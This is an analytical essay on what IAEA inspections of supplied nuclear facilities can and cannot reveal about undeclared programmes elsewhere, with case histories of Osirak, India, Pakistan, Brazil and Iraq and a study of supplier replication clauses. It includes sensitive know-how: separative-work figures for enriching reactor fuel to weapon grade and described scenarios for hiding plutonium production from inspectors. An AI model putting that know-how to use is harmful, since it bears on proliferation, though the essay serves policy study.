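# What inspecting a nuclear facility can show when capability is acquired elsewhere

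## Can inspecting a supplied facility reveal what a state has acquired elsewhere?

Inspecting a supplied facility usually cannot reveal what a state has acquired elsewhere. When one country sells another a reactor or an enrichment plant, the seller normally makes inspection a condition of the sale. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that checks nuclear material and facilities under agreements with states, then visit the facility, count its fuel and compare the count with the operator's records. This accounting and inspection, along with the seals and cameras that support it, is called safeguards. Safeguards can give good assurance against diversion, the removal of declared nuclear material from peaceful use, but a workshop at another site does not change the fuel count at the supplied facility.

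*The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes what inspectors could infer under the IAEA's first safeguards rules, of 1961, which applied to particular supplied reactors and their fuel. If inspectors confirmed that the fuel was still at the reactor, they could conclude that nobody had diverted it. If they found undeclared uranium in or around the core, where neutrons would turn part of it into plutonium, they could conclude that the operator was misusing the reactor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 widened the legal duty to cover all the nuclear material in a member state's peaceful activities, declared or not, but the means of checking grew more slowly. Myron Kratzer, who had helped negotiate the treaty's safeguards, stressed the breadth of that duty in testimony printed in the Senate Committee on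 Foreign Relations' *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981). He also told the senators that safeguards "are not an intelligence system" for searching a country for undeclared plants.

### How much a clean result proves

A clean inspection is evidence against a hidden programme only to the extent that the programme would have made a clean result less likely. *IAEA Safeguards Assessments* (Gruemm, Parsick and colleagues, 1981) makes a similar point about the agency's own work, that the assurance outsiders can take from a finding of no diversion depends on the capability to detect diversion. Inspectors have a high capability to detect it at a reactor where they count the fuel, but almost no capability to detect a centrifuge hall they have never heard of, so the reactor inspection would be clean whether or not the hall existed.

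Some invented numbers show how large the difference is. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of an undeclared programme somewhere in the country at 10%, and suppose inspectors never raise false alarms. Write p for that starting probability and d for the chance that an inspection would expose the programme if there were one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that remains after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

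If there is a 10% chance that a state has a programme elsewhere, and inspecting the facility would expose such a programme 2% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 9.8%. If inspectors could search the whole state and would expose the programme half the time, a clean result would lower it to 5.3%. If the chance of diversion from the facility itself is also 10%, and inspectors catch 95% of attempts, a clean result lowers it to about 0.6%.

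Repeated clean visits to an inspected plant probably add little evidence that a state has no hidden programme elsewhere. The 2% chance of exposure more plausibly reflects how few hidden programmes have any link to the plant than the chance of detection on each visit. Perhaps one hidden programme in fifty shares staff or a store-room with the plant, and the other forty-nine have no contact with it. In that case, the twentieth clean visit adds almost no new information, and the probability of a hidden programme, initially 10%, stays near 9.8%. If each visit instead carried a fresh 2% chance of exposure, twenty clean visits would lower that probability to 6.9%.

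False alarms weaken the evidence further. If inspectors would also wrongly suspect 2% of innocent countries, a clean result would leave the 10% unchanged.

### What a facility can give away

How close d comes to zero depends on how well the state separates its two efforts. A programme elsewhere needs people, equipment and uranium, which in a country with a small nuclear industry often come from the same few places.

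Dust in a supplied facility can carry evidence of nuclear work elsewhere. Inspectors can wipe surfaces in a declared plant and have a laboratory analyse the particles, a method called environmental sampling. A uranium particle enriched to a level the plant never handled must have come from outside, possibly on the overalls of a technician who works at two sites. It may also have arrived with second-hand equipment, so such a particle justifies further inquiry but does not prove that the state has acquired capability elsewhere.

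People are harder to track. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) thought inspectors would have to check where scientists and many technologists worked, and probably students as well. Their advice to the US State Department, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. If a reactor's chemists keep leaving for an institute nobody can describe, that is telling evidence of capability elsewhere, but only someone who knew the chemists would recognize it. A machine that is on the plant's inventory but missing from its floor can be similar evidence that the plant shares equipment with another site.

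A state may also buy things that do not fit its stated purpose. By 1981 Iraq had acquired some 200,000 pounds of yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate, although its French-supplied research reactor ran on highly enriched uranium. When the chairman of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations asked why Iraq might have bought it, Herbert Kouts, who headed nuclear energy research at Brookhaven National Laboratory, could not think of a reason. He also thought the reactor was well beyond what Iraq's level of technology required, but added that countries take on expensive, impractical projects for prestige, much as many run national airlines at a loss. Cropsey (1993), in *Controlling the Bomb*, lists Brazil, Italy, Niger and Portugal as Iraq's sources of uranium, and Italy as its source of plutonium extraction technology.

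Purchases like these can change an estimate substantially. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a state with a weapons programme is five times as likely to make such a purchase as a state without one. Learning of the purchase would raise the estimated probability of a programme from 10% to 36%, outweighing a decade of clean fuel counts. Safeguards can also bring such purchases to light. Portugal told the IAEA about its shipment because the reporting rules required it. Kouts argued that the information revealed simply because safeguards apply (where the facilities are, what they look like, what material they hold) was of "inestimable value". He rated the accounting much lower as a way of catching a clever cheat.

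### What the facility can lend to a programme elsewhere

A supplied facility can help a programme that its inspectors do not see. Operators trained there take their knowledge to their next job, and inspectors cannot detect that by counting fuel. The facility also gives the state a respectable reason to buy pumps, shielding and laboratory equipment. In *Lessons from Iraq* (1991), a letter from the Rocky Mountain Institute, its research director Amory Lovins called this an innocent-looking civilian "cover". Lovins, a committed opponent of nuclear power, argued from this that there should be no civil programmes at all, but evidence from one country cannot support such a broad claim.

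Fuel is the easiest contribution to calculate. Most power reactors burn uranium containing around 4% uranium-235, the fissile isotope, compared with 0.7% in natural uranium and about 90% in weapon-grade material. Enriching natural uranium to 4% takes well over half the work of enriching it to weapon grade, because enrichment mostly consists of removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while fuel at 4% has 24.

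Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). They give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on its fraction x of uranium-235,

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and the work equals the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the feed, each multiplied by its mass. Take 25 kilograms of 90% uranium as the target. That is about what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, an amount from which a state could make a nuclear explosive, according to Gruemm, in *Safeguards and Tamuz*. Let the waste contain 0.3% uranium-235. The formula then gives these figures:

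| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in waste | Feed needed | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | about 5,500 kg | about 4,800 SWU |
| Reactor fuel at 4% | 0.3% | about 600 kg | about 1,600 SWU |
| Reactor fuel at 4% | 2% | 1,100 kg | about 840 SWU |

Starting from reactor fuel therefore saves two-thirds of the enrichment work. A state with plenty of fuel but few centrifuges could cut the work further, to little more than a sixth of the original, by discarding waste that still contains a fair amount of uranium-235, as in the last row. A hidden plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would take nearly a year starting from natural uranium, four months starting from fuel, and two months if the state had fuel to spare. Real times would be longer, because reactor fuel comes as ceramic pellets in metal tubes and the state would first have to convert it into a gas that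 centrifuges can process. Conversion is far more difficult once the fuel has been used in a reactor, because of its radioactivity.

Inspectors would very likely notice the loss of 600 kilograms of uranium, because they count fuel assemblies and that is roughly the amount in two assemblies of a large power reactor, of the kind that Russia fuels at Bushehr in Iran. Whether they noticed in time would depend on how often they came and how fast the hidden plant worked, and they would know how fast it worked only if somebody had found it. Robert Selden of the Los Alamos National Laboratory told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that a state can design the weapon and make its non-nuclear parts before it touches any fissile material, so the warning that a diversion gives may be short.

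### The quarrel over Osirak

The reactor that prompted those Senate hearings, known as Osirak or Tamuz-1, had never run. France had sold it to Iraq, and French engineers were still building it near Baghdad when Israeli aircraft bombed it on 7 June 1981. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted inspection. Roger Richter, who had just resigned from the IAEA section responsible for inspecting Iraq but had never been there, told the senators that the inspections would have missed a plutonium programme based on the reactor.

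In Richter's scenario, Iraq turns its yellowcake into metal or oxide targets, using Italian-supplied equipment that inspectors do not visit. Operators place the targets in or around the core. Inspectors come about every four months and give weeks of notice. The operators can remove the targets within days, so the inspectors find only the declared fuel. Technicians then extract the plutonium in Italian-supplied hot cells, shielded rooms for handling radioactive material, which are not subject to inspection until Iraq declares that they contain nuclear material. The accounts balance throughout because nobody recorded the uranium in them. Richter said the IAEA "does not look for clandestine operations". He thought the reactor could yield 17 to 24 kilograms of plutonium a year.

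Gruemm, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department, replied in the agency's bulletin. On the theft of reactor fuel, he wrote that Iraq held about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, less than half a significant quantity, and that inspectors had counted and measured it. The agency had also worked out that an operator would make the most plutonium by removing the reflector elements, scattering 15 to 20 uranium elements through the core and packing more around the outside. This would produce one or two significant quantities a year, at 8 kilograms each. But the core sat in an open pool where an inspector could see the changed layout, and the outer blanket might need conspicuous extra cooling. The scheme would also use several cores of fuel a year, which only France could supply. Once larger amounts of fuel arrived, the agency meant to inspect every two weeks, and perhaps later to rely more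 on cameras. The IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, claimed in Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated* that inspectors or French technicians would detect secret work "with very high probability".

The IAEA had the stronger argument about the reactor itself, mainly because of the fuel. Richter's testimony did not address the dependence on France, and French technicians were due to stay until 1989. Kouts said that in their place he would look for heavy casks being moved and unusual traces on the control-room recorders, even if Iraq kept him out of the Italian rooms. Richter was also wrong to imply that three inspections a year was a legal limit. The US government pointed out, in written comments printed by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, that Iraq's agreement allowed up to 50 man-days of inspection a year at each of the two French reactors, some of it without notice.

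Still, much of the IAEA's case rested on inspections it had planned but not yet carried out. According to the same US comments, the inspections carried out so far would not have been enough to deal with secret plutonium production at an operating reactor of this type. The agency said it would have stepped them up, and Iraq had indicated that it would accept any approach that did not single it out, but the bombing ended any chance of testing these plans.

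Both sides considered only the plutonium route to a weapon. Gruemm argued that the uninspected Italian facilities did not matter because they were useless without plutonium, which Iraq could have made only in Tamuz-1. That was a fair answer about plutonium, but enrichment needs no reactor, and Iraq pursued it later in the decade at sites that no inspector visited. According to Thome (1992), when inspectors prepared to search the country in 1991, their knowledge of it came from the IAEA's twice-yearly visits.

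The later programme does not by itself confirm Richter's reading of Iraq's intentions. James Akins, a former US ambassador to Saudi Arabia, testified within weeks of the raid that Iraq had probably not been determined to get a bomb beforehand, or that its determination was at least doubtful, but that the raid had now made it determined. Kouts suspected that some Iraqi factions wanted weapons and others wanted a research tool or a showpiece. Both views are compatible with what Iraq did afterwards, and inspecting the reactor could not have shown which was right.

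### The judgement of 1946 and the reply to it

People have doubted inspection since nuclear control was first proposed. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for safeguards "by way of inspection and other means", but, as Carlson and colleagues recount, warned in the same declaration that no such system could by itself guarantee against a nation bent on aggression. Four months later *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* went further. Its consultants had set out to design an inspection system, but concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons would offer no security if it relied on inspection alone.

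They argued partly on technical grounds. Civil and military work follow the same path for most of its length, so what an inspector sees would often look the same for either purpose. Every stage of every route from ore to weapon needs some control, and control at any one point is too unreliable to be used alone. Inspectors also cannot search intelligently for a process whose principle they have never heard of.

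The consultants gave more weight to people and politics. They cited an estimate that a single gaseous-diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. They doubted that good scientists would take such jobs, and called the inspectors' motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They also expected friction between foreign inspectors and local staff, and constant suspicion between rival governments that would tempt some of them to cheat. They proposed moving the dangerous activities from national control to an international body. Inspection would still be vital, but there would be far less to inspect.

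Governments never agreed to that remedy, so inspection should be compared with no inspection. On that comparison, the reply to the 1946 judgement has some merit, because inspecting the easy routes pushes a determined state onto slower and more expensive ones. Selden told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that a programme which starts from ore, and must build its own reactor and processing plants, takes far longer than one which starts with weapon-usable material. Kouts said that if he wanted to build a bomb in secret, he would avoid a reactor like Osirak because buying its enriched fuel would attract attention. He would build, rather than import, a reactor that ran on natural uranium, probably with graphite. Iraq's eventual choice fits this pattern, since it turned to calutrons, the old and inefficient electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the 1940s.

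The slow route also helped Iraq hide its work. RMI's Lovins noted that Iraq built calutrons on a large scale without detection, in part because American analysts had assumed that nobody would choose them. This is very close to the 1946 warning about processes that inspectors do not think to look for. Delay helps other governments only if someone uses the time to look elsewhere. The prospect of delay can still deter some states altogether, and that may be the largest benefit of inspecting a supplied facility. But the analyst's starting 10% should already include that benefit, so a clean report is no reason to count it again.

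Good inspection also changes where the remaining risk lies. If the illustrative 10% risk consists of 5% for a programme that diverts material from the facility and 5% for one unconnected to it, the detection rates are still 95% and 2% respectively. After a clean inspection, the total risk falls to about 5.4%, and about 95% of what remains is the risk of a programme unconnected to the facility.

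## Can safeguards follow know-how out of a supplied facility?

Safeguards can legally follow know-how out of a supplied facility, but they rarely do in practice. Some supply agreements require a country to accept inspection at any further plant it builds with technology from the first. But inspectors first have to learn that the plant exists.

Material is easier to follow than know-how because its quantities have to add up. If an operator begins the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150, then 1,050 kilograms should remain. If inspectors find 1,040, they can ask whether measurement error accounts for the missing ten. Know-how can't be tracked this way because copying it leaves the original in place. A technician can photograph a centrifuge drawing and leave it in its drawer. Much of the important know-how also consists of skills that operators take to their next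 job.

Even with complete drawings, a state needs special steel, precise machine tools and years of trial and error to enrich uranium. Its purchases may reveal the effort, but the people who might notice them are exporters, customs officers and intelligence agencies rather than inspectors at the supplied facility.

According to Carlson and colleagues, the IAEA's first rules, from 1961, allowed safeguards to cover technological information supplied to a state as well as its reactors and fuel. The rules also separated the legal obligation (the "attachment" of safeguards) from the actual reports and inspections (their "application"), so an obligation can attach to a copied plant years before any inspector sees it.

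### India, Pakistan and Brazil

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the agreement did not provide for IAEA inspection because the agency did not yet exist. India made plutonium in CIRUS and separated it from the spent fuel in a plant its own engineers had built at Trombay, near Bombay. The plant used a chemical process that the United States had already made public. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Its government called the explosion peaceful and maintained that it had kept its promise.

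CIRUS was not inspected, so it is weak evidence about what inspection can miss. India's power reactors are better evidence. Canada supplied the design for two in Rajasthan, which came under inspection. India used what it learned there to build similar reactors near Madras, and kept those outside safeguards. Inspectors could confirm that the Rajasthan reactors were in peaceful use, but they had no right to inspect the ones near Madras.

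Pakistan's weapons programme had almost nothing in common with the facility that IAEA inspectors visited. Canada supplied that facility, KANUPP, a power reactor near Karachi that started up in the early 1970s, and the inspectors checked its fuel. Pakistan's highly enriched uranium came from centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch engineering laboratory that was a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs from his work there and the names of parts suppliers. Pakistan built an enrichment plant at Kahuta, which no IAEA inspector visited. The country had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no duty to report the plant. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Libya and Iran.

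A flawless inspection of KANUPP would have revealed nothing about Kahuta. A flawless inspection of Urenco's plant in the Netherlands would also have revealed nothing about it, because Khan took information but no uranium.

Brazil comes closest to the situation suppliers fear, in which a country runs inspected and uninspected nuclear industries side by side. On 27 June 1975 it signed an agreement with West Germany for eight power reactors and the technology of the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment. India's test had helped lead to the agreement. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the test contributed to a change in American policy on supplying nuclear fuel, which strengthened Brazil's belief that the United States was an unreliable supplier and that Brazil needed to enrich its own uranium.

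West Germany offered Brazil the jet nozzle, an experimental enrichment process that blows uranium gas along a tightly curved wall so that the heavier molecules drift outwards. It used a lot of electricity and never became commercial. From the late 1970s the Brazilian navy, working with a research institute in São Paulo, developed centrifuges instead, aiming to make fuel for submarine reactors. Inspectors visited the German-supplied facilities but not the navy's. Brazil, which was also outside the treaty at the time, announced in 1987 that it had mastered enrichment.

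Brazil presents the centrifuge as its own achievement, but it is hard to establish how much foreign help contributed. Brazil had few nuclear engineers, so some of those trained in the German programme probably worked in the navy's programme too, and general skills such as handling uranium gas are useful in both. This is only an inference from the size of the profession, and counting fuel at the German-supplied facilities could neither confirm nor refute it.

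### The replication clause

India's test led the main exporters to meet in London in 1975 and form what is now the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to the group's own history, circulated as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), they learned from the test that a country could misuse nuclear technology transferred for peaceful purposes. One response was the replication clause, a condition of supply that extends safeguards to later plants built with the transferred technology.

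West Germany and Brazil accepted such a clause in a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, signed on 26 February 1976 and printed in French as the IAEA's *Texte de l'accord de garanties du 26 février 1976* (1976). When West Germany first transfers technical information in a sensitive field, the IAEA receives a description of it. If Brazil then uses that information to design, build or operate a facility, it must report the facility to the IAEA, normally at the very earliest stage of the work. For 20 years after the IAEA receives the description, the agreement presumes that any Brazilian plant using the same or essentially the same process relies on the German information. If West Germany believes Brazil has failed to report a plant, it must promptly consult Brazil, and if they disagree, they must tell the IAEA at once.

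The obligation to accept inspection continues after the presumption that a new plant uses German information has expired. A plant built with that information in the twenty-fifth year would still require inspection, but somebody would have to show that its builders had used it. If the agreement had lapsed by then, building such a plant would bring the agreement back into force.

The suppliers adopted a similar rule for themselves in guidelines published as the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978). A supplier of enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water technology was to obtain the recipient's promise that later plants of the same type would also be under safeguards. (Reprocessing means extracting plutonium from used fuel.) The two texts differ in ways that affect what a state could get away with:

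| | West Germany–Brazil, 1976 | Suppliers' guidelines, 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Reactors, fuel fabrication, enrichment, reprocessing and other plants | Enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production |
| Form of the know-how | Any form, unless public | Data "in physical form", unless public |
| Start of the 20 years | When the IAEA receives the description | When the supplied plant, or a later one of the same type, first operates |
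| Who identifies a copy | Recipient; supplier can object | Recipient, or supplier after consulting it |

The starting date can make a large difference. If the IAEA received a description in 1976 and the first plant opened in 1986, the presumption would end in 1996 under the German agreement, but no earlier than 2006 under the guidelines. Under the guidelines, the presumption is also "conclusive", so a recipient could not rebut it with evidence that its engineers had worked everything out themselves.

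In letters to the IAEA printed with the guidelines, three suppliers, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland, said they could not yet fully apply the principles on technology transfer because they lacked the necessary laws.

### How a state can deny that a plant is a copy

The simplest way to avoid the presumption is to use a different process. The 1978 guidelines treat jet-nozzle and centrifuge plants as different types, so the Brazilian navy's centrifuges were not presumed to be copies of the jet-nozzle technology West Germany had sold. The 1976 agreement is worded a little more loosely, and a lawyer might have argued that both methods separate uranium by centrifugal force. The suppliers' list, which treats them as separate processes, would have been a good counterargument.

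Centrifuges use far less electricity, and Brazil had wanted them from the start, but West Germany could not share Urenco's technology without the consent of its Dutch and British partners. This early preference is a more ordinary explanation for Brazil's choice of centrifuges than a wish to avoid the clause.

Where the presumption does not apply, the supplier has to show that the plant used transferred information. The recipient can reply that the information was public, or that the supplier never designated it as covered, though both texts require designation. Under the 1978 guidelines, the recipient could also reply that the knowledge had arrived in somebody's head, which the guidelines did not cover. The German agreement avoided this gap by covering information in any form, though it would be hard to prove what an engineer learned on a training course in Germany and then used in São Paulo.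 The suppliers have since paid more attention to such intangible transfers, and in 2025 they finished reviewing their advice on controlling them.

India could have used several of these answers if the guidelines had existed earlier. The replication clause did not cover reactors, so the copies near Madras would have been allowed, and the chemistry of the Trombay plant was public. Pakistan would not have needed an answer, because the clause binds only a government that has agreed to it in return for supplies, and nobody had agreed to supply Pakistan with centrifuges.

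Brazil also had an unusually strong reason to deny any German contribution. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses such as submarine propulsion, as Carlson and colleagues point out. The 1976 agreement banned any military use of plants built with German information. If the navy had admitted using such information in its centrifuges, it would have had to let inspectors in and give up the submarine fuel that the centrifuges were being developed to produce.

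If the parties could not settle a dispute by negotiation, any of them could take it to an arbitration tribunal. The process could be slow, but the IAEA's governing board could order its own decisions to take effect in the meantime. A state could also avoid a dispute by not disclosing the plant.

### Covering everything, or withholding the know-how

A simpler alternative to tracing where each plant's technology came from was to sell only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland urged this in letters accompanying the 1978 guidelines, but the suppliers as a group adopted it only in 1992. Under that condition, it no longer matters legally whether a centrifuge came from Germany, the navy's own laboratory or a thief, because the state must declare the uranium in it.

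The replication clause was still in the guidelines in July 1992, as the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1992) shows, but it is missing from the version in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016). One remnant of the clause is that a supplier of enrichment technology should still seek a binding promise that no plant based on that technology will produce uranium enriched above 20%.

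Brazil's centrifuges came under inspection without anyone having to prove where they came from, because Brazil and Argentina signed an agreement in 1991 that put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The IAEA lists the agreement as in force from March 1994. A 1998 protocol, recorded with the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 26 February 1976*, suspended safeguards under the older agreement with Germany.

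Inspecting the uranium at Brazil's Resende centrifuge plant did not settle whether the machines were based on a foreign design. In 2004, while the plant was being built, Brazil refused to give inspectors a full view of it. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, IAEA officials alleged that walls and coverings hid some of the equipment, and Brazil replied that it was protecting proprietary technology. Inspectors can often verify uranium by measuring what enters and leaves such an enclosure, but they would have had to see the centrifuges to judge whether they resembled a foreign design.

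The suppliers tightened their rules for enrichment and reprocessing again in 2011. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011) identifies the main change as a set of conditions that the buyer must meet. As the IAEA text of 2016 gives them, the buyer must

- belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply fully with it;
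- have no serious and unresolved breach of its safeguards agreement before the IAEA's board;
- follow the suppliers' guidelines and have effective export controls;
- give the supplier guarantees on non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and resale;
- accept agreed standards of physical protection and international safety standards.

A buyer must also have safeguards on all its nuclear material, together with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access so that it can look for undeclared activity. Until the protocol is in force, the buyer can qualify with other suitable arrangements with the IAEA, including a regional accounting system like the one Brazil and Argentina have. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that favours strict export conditions, acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies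 them through its own law.

For established enrichment methods, the guidelines also ask suppliers to avoid handing over design and manufacturing technology, and to sell equipment only on terms that do not "permit or enable replication". In practice this points towards sealed "black box" plants, which the buyer can run but not open. Withholding know-how is more promising than tracking it, because nobody has to look for copies if the buyer cannot make them. But it does not prevent every leak. The guidelines let partners in a joint enrichment company share sensitive technology with one another, as Urenco's partners do, and Khan got his designs through a contractor to such a company. In that situation, security at the laboratory has to protect the technology, and the guidelines do ask suppliers to check that the buyer's security is at least as good as their own.

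Some buyers don't have to accept inspection of every nuclear facility they have. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, allowing exports to its inspected civil facilities even though it keeps other facilities outside safeguards. India promised to separate its civil and military facilities, but engineers can still move between them.

### What the clause is worth

The replication clause gives nobody the power to search for a copied plant. Under the 1976 agreement, the IAEA can inspect the facilities on its inventory, and a copied plant normally gets onto the inventory because Brazil reports it. A government building a secret plant for weapons is unlikely to report it. West Germany could object to an omission only if it knew about the plant. The clause therefore barely changes d, the chance that an inspection exposes a programme elsewhere.

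Defenders of the clause can answer that suppliers also need legal grounds to act once a plant is found. Without a legal duty, a government whose plant is discovered can say that it has done nothing wrong, as Pakistan could about Kahuta. The clause makes an unreported plant of the same type a breach in itself, so the supplier can object as soon as it finds one, perhaps before the plant has enriched any uranium, and does not have to prove that the state wants a bomb. The IAEA's board can order the state to correct the breach and, if it fails to, can impose the penalties in the agency's statute. The suppliers can also agree to stop nuclear exports, which would be a serious loss for a country waiting for reactors and fuel.

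This argument is serious, but its force depends on the supplier's willingness to accuse a customer. The State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy* reports that when the United States questioned the Brazilian deal before its signature, West Germany replied that it should not delay any longer, given the "legitimate interests of our nuclear industry". Beyond IAEA safeguards, the only control West Germany planned on plutonium was a veto on re-export. A government with such commercial interests has reasons not to look very hard for a second plant.

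A determined supplier, on the other hand, can act without a replication clause. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India and Pakistan in 1976. Pakistan then had the burden of learning to make its own fuel for KANUPP, but its centrifuge programme at Kahuta went ahead. A replication clause would have made Canada's legal case easier but probably would not have changed the outcome, because the centrifuge programme did not depend on anything Canada sold.

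The clause adds more when outsiders are more likely to find a copied plant in time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they have a 10% chance of doing so, and the clause raises the chance that suppliers then cut off trade from 40% to 80%. The overall chance of a cut-off rises from 4% to 8%, a gain of four percentage points. If outsiders had a 50% chance of finding the plant in time, the overall chance would be 20% without the clause and 40% with it, a gain of twenty points.

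## Which undeclared programmes existed beside inspected facilities, and what exposed them?

Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran and South Korea hid seven nuclear programmes from the IAEA, two of them in Iran, while its inspectors were visiting declared facilities in those countries. Other governments' intelligence agencies were the first to expose four of the programmes. Inspectors were the first to expose only one, in North Korea, where they found traces of work done inside a plant they were already visiting.

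All six countries had the comprehensive safeguards agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, which cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear material. They had to report most of what they hid, unlike India and Pakistan, which stayed outside the treaty.

### What inspectors saw at Tuwaitha

Iraq's safeguards agreement dated from 1972. In the 1980s inspectors came twice a year to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, south-east of Baghdad, where they checked a Soviet-built research reactor, the small French reactor Tamuz-2, a fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, puts the declared areas at little more than a quarter of the site. Dombey (1991) recounts in *Arms and Saddam* that after the last visit before the Gulf War, in November 1990, the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had diverted any material, and on that point it was right.

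Elsewhere on the same site, Iraqi scientists were trying five ways of enriching uranium. They got furthest with electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions and the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve. From 1982 they built several generations of calutrons, the machines that do this, at Tuwaitha. They also worked there on gas centrifuges, chemical enrichment, lasers and gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a porous barrier.

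Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who later uncovered this work, defend their predecessors in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. They point out that safeguards covered declared nuclear material rather than buildings, so an inspector at the reactor had no routine right to inspect neighbouring buildings. The IAEA could demand a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and there is no record of any treaty member asking for one in Iraq or offering evidence that would justify it.

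Inspectors also missed a small violation in the reactor they did inspect. The Soviet Union had supplied a model fuel bundle for display. The Iraqis filled it with uranium, irradiated it and extracted about three grams of plutonium. They got another three grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. This was Richter's scenario for Osirak with less than a thousandth of a significant quantity. It does not show that the full version would have worked.

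### The plants away from Tuwaitha

Iraq planned to produce enriched uranium at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, in a plant that a Yugoslav firm built to Iraqi specifications. The plant was meant to hold 90 calutrons and produce around 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. When the war began, eight calutrons were running and seventeen were being assembled. Iraq was also building a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat, further north.

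Estimates differ on how close this came to producing a bomb. Davis and Kay thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material. In *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, Albright (1997) used the Tarmiya plant's monthly progress reports, which recorded frequent breakdowns and beam currents well below the design level. He concluded that the plant could not have produced its first 15 kilograms from natural uranium before mid-1993, and probably not for a year or two after that. His estimate is more reliable because it uses the plant's actual performance instead of its design figures.

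Iraq's centrifuge programme started in 1987 at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, and depended heavily on German help. In 1988 two German specialists brought the Iraqis secret centrifuge drawings, and others later brought technical reports and components. About 20 Iraqis took courses at Interatom, a company that built pipework for Urenco's enrichment plants. By their own account, they also slipped into classified areas to copy the layout. The technology leaked through contractors rather than an inspected plant, as it had to Pakistan a decade earlier.

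Iraq needed less outside help with calutrons. The United States had published most of the technology after the Second World War, and none of the materials or components were on export control lists. Some of the skills came from ordinary university courses. Dombey recalls that Iraqi doctoral students at his British university often proposed weapon-related topics, and that staff steered them towards seemingly harmless projects, such as preparing ion sources, which are a central part of a calutron.

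Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear official, says this separation between inspected and secret plants dates from the 1970s. By his account, Iraq planned to buy complete facilities abroad under safeguards, then either defeat the inspections or build undeclared copies. Other Iraqi scientists have disputed much of his account, and Iraq denied intending to misuse the French reactor. The secret plants Iraq built were not copies of anything suppliers had openly sold it.

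Davis and Kay estimated that by 1991 Iraq's undeclared programme employed some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Iraq also held nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. Yet the fuel at the two reactors matched the records at every visit. In November 1991 Douglas Hogg, a British minister, told Parliament that the IAEA's reports had indicated no significant diversion but that Iraq had still circumvented safeguards (Hansard, 1991).

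Some of the secrecy was within the rules. At the time, states had to report a new plant only 180 days before it first received nuclear material, so Iraq did not yet have to report Ash Sharqat. Tarmiya was different because it had already enriched uranium. Dombey, who thought the United States was stretching the law, called even that breach ambiguous because the quantity was so small, but the IAEA's board found Iraq in violation in July 1991.

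Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, argues that the wider access inspectors later gained under the Additional Protocol would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. Baute ran the IAEA's Iraq office and had an interest in defending the agency, but he is probably right about Tuwaitha, since the protocol lets inspectors into any building on a declared site. However, Iraq might have continued the work elsewhere. It moved its diffusion and centrifuge team to Rashdiya in 1987 because of a quarrel between officials, and could have moved the calutron laboratories too.

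### How Iraq's programme came to light

Iraq's defeat in 1991 gave inspectors powers that no state had ever accepted in peacetime. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, lists them. They could go anywhere without notice, take documents and samples, question staff and fly over the country, and Iraq had no right to refuse. Iraq first denied having any weapon-usable material. On 27 April it listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim, but, as FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* recounts, it left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Rashdiya and the weapons laboratory at Al Atheer. (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists.)

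American intelligence had not understood Tarmiya either. During the war, analysts thought it might make centrifuges or missiles. A pilot diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying equipment out. The coalition treated the site as important and bombed it heavily only after that.

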